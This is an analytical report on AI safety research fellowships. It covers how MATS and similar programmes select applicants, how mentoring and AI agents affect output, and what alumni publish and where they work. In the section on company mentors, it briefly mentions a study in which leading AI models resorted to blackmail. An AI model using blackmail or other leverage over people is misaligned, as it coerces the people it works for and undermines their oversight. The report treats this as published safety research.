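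The author nevertheless recommends using the score as a hard floor, arguing that streams almost never rank anyone in the bottom 30 to 40% of the applicants who reach them. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth and 30% in the third-lowest tenth, compared with 38% in the highest. A floor at the 30th percentile would have excluded about a quarter of the ranked empirical applicants in that table.

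*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines the side routes by which some low scorers reached the streams. Nanda, who picks his fellows through a separate process, had trained 14 people who failed the second stage, and 8 of them were still ranked, mostly through that process. MATS also let through 14 people with very high coding scores, and streams ranked 5 of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest a mentor who has already worked with someone may value qualities the formula misses.

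### Predicting mentors' ratings

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well application data predict fellows' performance in three earlier cohorts. Mentors' rankings of applicants show whose applications they liked, so the study instead measures performance by averaging the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The application data included coding scores, education and counts of skills at different levels, as well as central review scores in the later two cohorts.

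The measure is R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application data account for. It is 0 if the data don't help predict ratings and 1 if they predict ratings exactly.

| Cohort (summer 2026 was the tenth) | Fellows | R² | R² corrected for chance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.077 | About 0 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.339 | 0.23 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.264 | 0.12 |

The author concludes that application data explain less than 25% of the variation. Two of the three raw figures are higher than that, but raw figures are too high because a regression always fits some noise. With nine useless features and 55 fellows, R² would average about 0.17. The last column applies the standard correction, assuming that the author used five features for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. All three corrected figures are below 25%.

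These results describe only people whom MATS admitted, which weakens the correlations through what statisticians call range restriction. When everyone in a group has a high score, their scores differ little, so other influences explain more of the variation in their work. Suppose that a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants (an R² of 0.25) and that a programme admits the top 5.7% by that score. For normally distributed scores, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.21 (an R² of 0.04). MATS did not admit people strictly by the features in this regression, so the real distortion was probably smaller. A low R² among fellows therefore doesn't show whether selection works well or badly, because no mentor rated the people MATS rejected.

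The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation across the four ratings in each of four cohorts. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. Mentors also differ in how strictly they mark, and they are rating people they chose. If half of the variation in ratings came from differences between mentors, even a perfect measure of applicants' ability would have an R² of at most 0.5.

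None of this shows whether grading by language model is better or worse than what it replaced. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, scores from human reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings in two cohorts. A language model's counts of the familiar, applied and expert skills on each résumé explained about 5% and 6%. This comparison is unfair to the 2026 system because its full score uses more detailed grades, which nobody had computed for earlier fellows. Mentors had not yet rated the 2026 fellows.

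The closest thing to an independent check on the new score is a take-home test that Anthropic designed for megastream applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between MATS scores and test results among the 87 people who took the test. The confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26, and range restriction also applies here, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

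### Coding tests, references and publications

Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same commercial coding test, from CodeSignal. Those with higher scores were more likely to be admitted, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. Among those admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which reports these correlations, treats the result as one of the website's most reliable findings and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

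But the selection process could produce this pattern even if coding ability matters. Applicants with mediocre coding scores usually get in because they are impressive in another way, so the weaker coders among the fellows may be unusually good researchers. The same effect could explain why fellows with higher coding scores tended to have lower ratings for commitment to AI safety in the first two of these cohorts (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33). The results are good evidence that coding scores don't distinguish better fellows from worse ones once MATS has chosen them. If MATS stopped testing applicants, though, it might admit people who struggle to run experiments. It has kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants to its winter 2027 cohort.

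References from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants get ranked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants who had such a reference and 7.2% of those who didn't. These references were less useful for predicting performance. In the ninth cohort, mentors rated fellows with an AI safety referee 7.65 out of 10 on average and the others 7.31. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* shows that the reference added nothing to the prediction after accounting for the central reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 0.49 points less than those without, but this is weak evidence against academic referees because each group had only about 40 people and the sample included only accepted applicants. The advantage in getting ranked may reflect real experience in the field,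 but it also favours people who already know someone there.

A record of publication is the best predictor of later publication. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application data separated fellows who later published from those who didn't with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. Reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications contributed most in the two cohorts that had such scores. The author tested the model on the same people used to fit it, and expects all four AUCs to be lower on new applicants. One cohort had only 21 people, and its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97.

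MATS also offered streams a test of research taste, in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top category and 12% of those in its bottom one. The test's results were almost unrelated to the main score, so it may measure something that the formula doesn't. But 24 of the 393 people who took it were flagged for misusing AI tools, and their average mark matched that of the top category. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a task allows it. As AI improves, mentors will learn less from written take-home tests unless MATS supervises the tests or lets everyone use the same tools.

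### Acceptance rates and applicants' time

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. At some later point, according to Kidd, the rate was about 15%. By summer 2025 it was 4.3% of those who started an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 5.7% for summer 2026 lies between those two figures, so it is not clear that getting in became any harder that year. The number of completed applications did rise sharply, from 1,296 for the ninth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

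Pivotal told candidates for its summer 2026 round that it accepts about 3% of applicants. SPAR is easier to get into, partly because each project selects separately. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Stronger or more committed applicants may apply to more projects, so these figures may overstate how much an extra application improves a person's chances.

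According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants will have gained experience since their first application, and people with little chance may not have reapplied.

MATS estimated that its general application for summer 2026 would take one to two hours, but applicants who advance also face tests, questions from individual streams and interviews. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours for one applicant, who had nine interviews in a single week and thought this untypical. If 2026 applicants spent three hours each when rejected before the stream stage and fifteen when they went forward to the streams, they spent about 16,000 hours in total, or about 130 hours per offer. That total is about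 a quarter of the time 126 fellows would work in a 12-week programme.

*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, by Pivotal's staff, offers a simple way to decide whether applying is worthwhile. The expected value is the chance of success times the net gain from the fellowship, plus a small value for what the applicant learns, minus the cost of the time spent applying. In one example, a student has a 2% chance of success. The fellowship would be worth £7,500 to her in money and £8,000 in other benefits, but she would give up £3,000 of part-time work, so her net gain would be £12,500. Two per cent of that is £250. Adding £10 for what she learns and subtracting £80 for four hours' work on the application leaves £180 in favour of applying.

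The field as a whole, however, benefits from an extra applicant only if she is better than the person she displaces. When there are already many strong candidates, that gain may be worth less than the time she and the reviewers spend on her application. Pivotal has since shortened its form, which should take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

### The case for and against such selectivity

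The main argument for selecting so strictly is that mentors have little time. At MATS each fellow normally gets at least an hour a week with a mentor, and a fellow who needs constant help takes time from the others. Central scoring also spares mentors from reading most of the applications. Even if the score cannot identify the best researchers, it can screen out people with no relevant skills with little effort, and the website's author thinks that finding the weakest applicants is the most we can expect from a formula.

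That argument supports a minimum standard more than it supports an acceptance rate of 5%. The same author thinks fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork. When MATS was still accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who could find no better option. SPAR also tells applicants that the difference between those it accepts and those it rejects can be small. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes a fellow whom several programmes rejected before MATS accepted them, and who then gave the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium with a co-author. One success proves little about how often programmes make such mistakes, but with hundreds of capable people near the cutoff, they must make many.

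Programmes can reduce the harm to applicants they reject by directing them to training or to programmes that suit them better. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, includes templates for rejection letters that do this. Such letters take almost no effort to send, though they don't create more places.

If selection near the cutoff is mostly noise, programmes could take more people with little loss of quality, provided they could find the mentors and money. The ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* are consistent with this. Fellows in the sixth to ninth cohorts averaged 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52, with no sign of decline as the programme grew. The share of fellows averaging 8 or more rose from 25% to 40% between the eighth and ninth cohorts, when MATS introduced some central review, although the author describes the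 ratings as stable. However, different mentors rated each cohort, and they may judge fellows against their current peers.

A more basic disagreement is about what programmes should select for. Some in the field think the typical MATS fellow is now better at machine learning but understands less about why advanced AI might be dangerous, and that fierce competition rewards people who are good at meeting admission criteria. Others reply that most mentors need people who can run experiments well, and that fellows can learn to judge which problems matter while doing research. Mentors' ratings cannot settle this, because a mentor who mainly values experimental skill will rate skilled experimenters highly.

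A partial lottery would provide better evidence. A programme could set a minimum standard, fill most places as it does now, and draw the rest at random from the other applicants who meet the standard. Comparing the two groups of fellows would show how much the final ranking adds, with far less range restriction than in MATS's data. Following the applicants who lost the draw would show what similar people achieve without a fellowship.

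## Mentorship and whether it limits output

Programmes say they turn away many capable applicants mainly because mentors' time is scarce. MATS has said that it would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one, because it considers mentors' time its bottleneck. If that is right, more money and applicants will add little to what the programmes publish.

### What mentors do each week

MATS promises each fellow at least an hour a week with a mentor, and mentors use the time differently. In one stream on AI control, the mentor and fellow go through the fellow's research log, and the mentor answers written updates within two days. A stream on agent foundations adds a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, fellows often get two or three hours a week and spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning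 about their projects, according to MATS.

A hypothetical project shows what these meetings are for. A fellow wants to know whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. Before she starts, her mentor helps her narrow the question to one model, one kind of lie and a result that would change someone's mind. Three weeks later, the probe is right 95% of the time. The mentor asks whether the lies in her test set are longer than the true statements. She checks, and a classifier that uses only the length of each statement does almost as well. They must then decide whether to build a better test set or drop the project. If the probe still works on a better test set, the mentor comments on drafts and cuts claims that the experiments don't support.

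An experienced researcher might ask about length within a minute, while a beginner could lose a month by not thinking of it. Researchers use the term "research taste" for this kind of judgement about which questions are worth asking, which results to distrust and when to give up.

### What research managers take over

MATS also employs research managers to keep projects moving. They meet most fellows and mentors weekly, help with research plans and stalled projects, and may coach fellows on productivity, grant applications or conference submissions.

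The research manager role at MATS grew out of a trial in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. A MATS staff member met each of his fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute it needed and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. Perez got a written summary, which he said provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. ERA divided the work in a similar way in 2023, with mentors supplying subject expertise and research managers overseeing the project.

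Research managers also hear about problems that fellows hide from their mentors. At MATS a mentor's endorsement helps decide who gets an extension, so a fellow whose project is failing has a reason not to tell their mentor.

Research managers save mentors less time than one might expect. In a MATS survey after the winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor estimated gaining 4 productive hours over ten weeks, and the median fellow estimated gaining 10. Most mentors (57%) said they would probably not have given fellows this extra time themselves, so research managers seem mostly to provide help that fellows would not otherwise have had.

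Each research manager can serve 15 to 20 fellows, so a cohort of 120 needs only six to eight. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that they are still hard to recruit and argues that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. But 40% of the MATS mentors who had worked with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

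### Who chooses the question

At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. MATS's megastream works similarly, but fellows can also pitch their own ideas. They have about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences.

Other MATS streams differ in how much the mentor decides. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. The AI control mentor offers several projects and will consider a fellow's own idea. In agent foundations, the mentor and fellow choose a topic together through discussion, ideally by the second week.

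Fellows have the most freedom at GovAI, where they do a governance project "of their choice", according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). Apart Research's hackathons let people try out an idea before they commit to it, and promising work can continue in Apart's fellowship. Participants have submitted more than 1,700 projects and the fellowship has had just over 100 researchers, according to Apart Research's *About*, so most of these ideas go no further at Apart.

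Projects proposed by mentors suit a short programme. A fellow with twelve weeks can't spend five of them looking for a question, and a mentor will probably give more attention to a project she already wanted done. But the fellow gets little practice at choosing questions, a skill employers value highly. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Some interviewees said that a three-month project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

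Pitching also gives senior researchers much influence over what fellows study. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* compares each fellowship project to a bet. Even a mentor who wants fellows to explore has to contend with the fellows' need for something to show employers. One MATS mentor, who thought most projects at a recent poster session were shallow, chose his next fellows partly for their willingness to spend the whole programme thinking.

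### Whether mentors are the bottleneck

In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of MATS's mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 also said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many junior ones before quality falls, so their organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. These were impressions from conversations, mostly about permanent jobs. Some large organisations had room to supervise more staff but could not get approval to hire them.

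MATS, at least, has no shortage of people willing to mentor. It accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. It has also added mentors faster than fellows. In winter 2023–24, about 20 mentors shared 63 fellows, or roughly three fellows per mentor. For summer 2026, MATS planned 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 per mentor.

Good mentors may still be scarce. When MATS assesses a mentor, it considers how much the person's research could reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of that research, how much mentoring experience the person has and what they would do if they weren't mentoring. An excellent supervisor with an unfashionable research agenda could fail on the first two criteria. MATS hasn't reported how fellows do under the mentors who narrowly qualified, so the 27% could reflect either a shortage of good supervisors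 or strong opinions about what they should supervise.

The number of mentors is also a poor measure of the hours they give. In winter 2023–24 fellows reported an average of three hours a week of contact with their mentor. With 63 fellows and 20 mentors, that is about nine hours a week per mentor, or somewhat less because group meetings serve several fellows at once. If the average were still three hours in summer 2026, each of the 100 mentors would need to give only 3.6 hours a week. MATS has in effect got round the shortage of hours by spreading the work over more people. Many of them are co-mentors who attend meetings as needed, which someone with a full-time job at an AI company can manage more easily than nine hours a week.

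Money has sometimes been a tighter limit than mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, even after cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. It estimated that the cut allowed it to take about 18 more people, over a quarter of the cohort.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for. The limit on how many they accept is their admission standard, or their ability to recognise applicants who meet it.

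Less prestigious programmes may not have MATS's surplus of volunteer mentors. The same review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, evidently using a much broader definition than the earlier estimate of 500 to 650 full-time places. At MATS's ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, those fellows would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentoring places, in a field with perhaps 780 full-time technical staff. Programmes can close the gap only by giving each mentor more fellows, using the same mentors several times a year, or recruiting academics and recent fellows, which adds mentors quickly but lowers their average experience.

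Programmes seem to be short of time from experienced mentors they trust, and at MATS a lack of money has at times limited growth as much as a lack of mentoring has.

### How output depends on mentors' hours

Suppose a programme has *M* mentors who each give *t* hours a week to *r* fellows. Each fellow gets *t*/*r* hours. If *p*(*t*/*r*) is the chance that a fellow with that much mentoring finishes a good paper, then

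Papers = *M* × *r* × *p*(*t*/*r*)

Doubling the number of fellows per mentor increases output only if halving each fellow's mentoring reduces the success rate by less than half. The table applies this to 100 mentors and 120 fellows, using invented rates for the share of fellows who finish a good paper. For one, two and four hours of mentoring a week, the rates are 40%, 50% and 55% in the "weak effect" column and 20%, 50% and 80% in the "strong effect" column.

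| Change | Hours per mentor | Fellows per mentor | Hours per fellow | Papers, weak effect | Papers, strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Twice the fellows | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 96 | 48 |
| Twice the mentors' hours | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 66 | 96 |
| Both | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2 | 120 | 120 |

Much of the disagreement about mentors is about how much an extra hour of mentoring helps. If it helps little, a programme should admit more people, and its main constraint is the money to pay them. If it helps a lot, output is limited by mentors' hours, and admitting more people reduces the number of good papers.

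### What mentoring adds

Programmes have asked participants what they thought of their mentors, which is a weak test. MATS's winter 2023–24 fellows gave their mentorship an average of 8.1 out of 10. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of them, and half of the rest chose their peers. On a ten-point scale, the fellows rated their research taste 1.35 points higher than before the programme. One remote participant, whose mentor meetings fell to 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last two or three weeks, reported doing the project mostly alone, with help from other people.

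None of these figures has a comparison group, although one was available. Asked what they would have done without MATS, 24% of the fellows expected to do alignment research alone and 13% expected to do it with another mentor. MATS could have followed rejected applicants with similar plans and compared their work with the fellows'. It could also study how mentoring affects fellows' work by offering a randomly chosen group an extra hour a week.

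Research on academic science offers better evidence that supervisors matter. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied doctoral students in mathematics at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed leading professors from some of these universities for reasons unrelated to the students' ability, so Waldinger could separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to seek them out. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points.

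The evidence on how many students a mentor should take is more ambiguous. *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used family trees of mathematicians and their doctoral students. Mathematicians who trained few students had students who went on to train 37% more of their own than expected. Those who trained many had similar results with their early students, but the students they took on in the last third of their careers trained 31% fewer than expected. One possible explanation is that busy, eminent supervisors have less time for each student. However, the number of students someone trains is a poor measure of research quality.

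A doctorate also lasts years, while most fellowships last months. Waldinger's result makes it likely that the quality of fellows' mentors matters, but it can't show whether a second or third hour of mentoring a week does.

### Mentors from a few companies

Many of the most sought-after mentors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All the mentors in Anthropic's own programme work there, and the company also runs the megastream's pitch session. MATS's other mentors come from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and the policy institute RAND. MATS doesn't say how many mentors each employer provides, so it is hard to say how much of the programme would continue if the three AI companies withdrew.

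According to MATS, Neel Nanda of DeepMind has worked with about 60 of its fellows. The programme had supported just over 500 people by January 2026, so he has helped to train roughly one in eight of them. MATS could lose him if he changed jobs or if DeepMind introduced a new rule on outside work.

Company mentors know which problems arise in the most capable models, and they can help fellows who do good work get hired. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time. But a fellow who hopes to be hired may never propose a project that would embarrass her mentor's employer. Anthropic has published unflattering work by its fellows, including the study in which leading models, Anthropic's among them, resorted to blackmail, which is evidence that it doesn't simply suppress such work. However, published papers can't show whether company priorities keep fellows from studying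 some questions, because projects that nobody proposed don't appear in them. Mentors at universities, government institutes and independent nonprofits provide some protection against this, as long as they supervise fellows equally well.

### AI agents and junior researchers

AI agents can now do much of the work that mentors give to fellows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over the six months before OpenAI's previous report, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would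 take a human four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Faster experiments could make mentors' time scarcer. If a fellow runs three experiments a week and each takes 20 minutes to discuss, a one-hour weekly meeting is enough. With AI agents she might run nine, which would take three hours to discuss. The mentor would then have to find two more hours or leave six results unexamined. Junior researchers may also be poor at checking the agents' work. People MATS interviewed said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and later have to rewrite it.

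The mentor's load would grow less if agents could also supply some of the judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* by separating the choice of experiments from running them. A model or a human expert decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor. The eight problems included choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much processor time each model needed to match the best human attempt. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 would get a multiplier of 2.

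The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The baseline was strong because it was the best attempt on each problem from at least two specialists, who had first been paid to study the relevant literature. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

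If a fellow's problem resembles these, she could therefore already ask an agent which experiment to run next and often get better advice than from a human expert. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a fixed problem, quick feedback and a numerical score. The fellow with the lie-detecting probe had a good score at the start, and the mentor helped by doubting it.

Agents look weaker when they have to choose the question. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments, ranked by promise. Other agents then ran the proposals, including the lowest-ranked ones. Language models judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, according to the judges. The agents' top-ranked proposals matched the judges' favourites more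 often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they were better than whichever proposal the agent wrote down first. So an agent can give a fellow a useful list of ideas, but she still needs someone to tell her which to pursue.

Academic scientists already divide the work in roughly this way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists often asked ChatGPT for broad directions, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

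On present evidence, agents can take over some of a mentor's routine advice on projects with a clear measure of success. They help less with choosing questions, doubting results and deciding when to stop, which take up more of the mentor's time as experiments become easier to run. This could change within a year if the trend Jaffe and Sherburn measured continues and extends to problems where success is harder to judge.

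Agents also take up time that mentors could spend on fellows. A researcher with two spare hours a week can supervise a beginner or direct several agents, and the agents will often produce results sooner. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste. Fellowships are one of the main places where people develop that taste, by working on real projects under someone who already has it. If mentors choose agents over beginners, they may publish more in the short run but train fewer people who could replace them.

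## What participants publish and where they go

Programmes usually cite the papers their participants publish and the jobs they take afterwards as evidence that the programmes work. MATS has released the most detailed publication record. By May 2026, 215 of 382 people (56%) from its fifth to ninth cohorts had published at least one paper, but that figure combines people who finished two years earlier with others who had barely begun to write.

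### Publications by MATS cohort

The counts in the table come from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which draws on an internal tracker of alumni's papers.

| Cohort | Main programme | Fellows | With at least one paper | Share | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | Winter 2023–24 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
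| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | Summer 2024 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | Winter 2024–25 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | Summer 2025 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |
| All | | 382 | 215 | 56% | | |
| All except 9.0 | | 295 | 203 | 69% | | |

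Cohorts with numbers ending in .1 are extension phases, not separate intakes. MATS describes 5.1 as a four-month extension, from April to July 2024, for fellows who had just finished the winter programme. The table lists each person once, under their latest cohort, so the 5.0 row contains only people who stopped after the main programme.

In every cohort, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish. Excluding the ninth cohort, 134 of 179 extension fellows (75%) had a paper, compared with 69 of the 116 who stopped earlier (59%). Extra time must explain some of the difference. Fellows in 5.1 generally said that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results.

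But MATS also chose who stayed for the extension. Applicants to 5.1 needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, usually, their own grant, and 36 of 50 got in. In more recent cohorts, MATS has accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*. A fellow whose experiments are going well in week ten is more likely to apply, get her mentor's endorsement and finish a paper, which she might have finished even without the extension.

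Combining the two phases of each cohort is therefore safer, and gives publication rates of 65% for the fifth, 76% for the sixth, 77% for the seventh and 59% for the eighth. Comparing only the .0 rows would be misleading, because the share of fellows who stayed on rose from about half in the fifth cohort to 78% in the eighth. The few who did not stay on in 2025 were probably a less promising group than those who did not in 2024.

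The ninth cohort's rate is only 14% mostly because its fellows had had at most six months to publish. Such figures can change quickly. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 6 of the 18 respondents from the eighth cohort who were later listed under 8.1 reported a publication. By the following May, 47 of all 75 people in that group had one. If the ninth cohort's rate eventually falls within the range of the previous four, 51 to 67 of its 87 fellows will publish, and the overall rate will be 66 to 71%.

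Citations depend even more on time. The mean falls from over 40 per fellow in the fifth cohort to about 2 in the ninth, which is not evidence that the later work is worse. One popular paper can also shift the mean a lot in groups this small. If each mean covers everyone in its row, the 14 people who published in 5.0 averaged about 77 citations each, and the 19 in 5.1 about 60. So the extension fellows were more likely to publish, but those who did averaged fewer citations. The order was the same in the sixth cohort and reversed in the seventh and eighth.

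The number of fellows with papers also differs from the number of papers. When it was recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, or about one paper for every three fellows. Most fellows still have a paper, because several often share one. With a median of three papers, the 33 people in 6.1 had at least 65 authorships between them, many of which may be for the same papers. The tracker also includes work that alumni did later for an employer or a university, so it partly measures their early careers rather than what they achieved during the programme.

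### Anthropic's fellows

According to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part in its fellowship by the autumn of 2026, and over 65% of them had published, counting only work from the fellowship itself. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported higher figures for the first cohort, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% joining the company.

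Delay alone could account for the drop in publications. Suppose that 60 of 200 fellows finished so recently that only 30% of them have published. An overall rate of 65% would then mean that 112 of the other 140, or 80%, had published.

The wording also changed. Someone with a manuscript under review has "produced" a paper but may not have "published" it, while published work can include software or a blog post. These differences have opposite effects, and it is hard to tell which is larger.

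The programme also changed. The first cohort had six months, and Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Later fellows have had four months and a looser goal of producing something public. The first cohort was also small, with 10 to 15 planned places. If 10 of 12 people wrote papers, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 55% to 95%, so a later rate of 65% would not be clear evidence of a decline. The 80% may just have been a good result that Anthropic kept advertising. A later notice, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes the figure to "one of our earlier cohorts".

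The number of fellows the company has hired has grown more than tenfold, while the hiring rate has dropped only slightly, from 40% to 35%. Forty per cent of the first cohort was about five people, whereas 35% of nearly 200 is close to 70.

### What other programmes report

| Programme | Output reported | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, cohorts 5.0 to 8.1 | 203 of 295 fellows with a paper | 69% of fellows |
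| Anthropic | Published work by over 65% of 200-plus fellows | Over 65% of fellows |
| LASR Labs | One paper from each team | One paper per 3–4 participants |
| Apart Research | 22 peer-reviewed publications, 105 fellows | One paper per 5 fellows |
| SPAR | Over 50 publications, over 800 people | One paper per 16 people |
| Pivotal | None | Unknown |

Most of the apparent gap between the top and the middle of this table arises because some rows count people and others count papers. Every team at LASR Labs has to write a paper, so nearly every participant should be an author. Apart Research's figures from November 2025 list 22 papers and 105 fellows. If each paper had four fellows as authors, up to 88 fellows could be authors. With two fellows per paper, the maximum would be 44.

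LASR Labs gives more detail than most programmes about where its papers were accepted. It reports that workshops accepted all five of its 2024 papers and that leading conferences accepted half of those from spring 2025. Its recent work includes three papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, one of which the organisers chose for a talk. Workshops are much easier to get into than main conferences, so this is a real improvement, although the number of papers is small.

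SPAR's figures are harder to reconcile. Most of its projects lead to papers, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, but Kairos, which runs SPAR, counts just over 50 publications from more than 800 people. In autumn 2025 SPAR had 309 participants on 80 projects, or about four per project. At that ratio, 800 people would have worked on about 200 projects, and only about a quarter of those would have led to a publication. Many of the other papers may be unpublished drafts, or come from recent rounds and appear later. SPAR's participants also work part-time and unpaid, so a lower publication rate than at MATS is unsurprising.

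Pivotal has 129 alumni from seven cohorts and lists where some of them went, but it gives no publication rate. Its fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10, though Pivotal's staff caution that such scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact.

### Where alumni work

The first large survey of MATS alumni dates from 2024 and covers the four programmes up to summer 2023. Of the 72 alumni who replied to MATS, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. 68% had published alignment research, most often as posts on LessWrong.

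Only 46% of alumni, 72 of about 157, replied to the survey, and 78% of those, or 56 people, were still in the field. The share of all alumni still in the field would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left, and 90% if they had all stayed. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but people with good news are more likely to answer, so 78% may be too high.

Results were less encouraging in a smaller follow-up of the 5.1 extension. Five months after the extension ended, MATS had answers from 18 of the 36 fellows. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, one was at a technical safety organisation and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One fellow co-founded Decode Research. The fellows finished in summer 2024, before Anthropic's fellowship existed,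 so the job market may have been worse for them than for later cohorts.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which it could match to a cohort. About 64% of those 106 reported a publication since the programme, and 33% reported a paper at a top conference. If the survey went to all 446 people who had been fellows by then, the response rate was about 28%, lower than in 2024.

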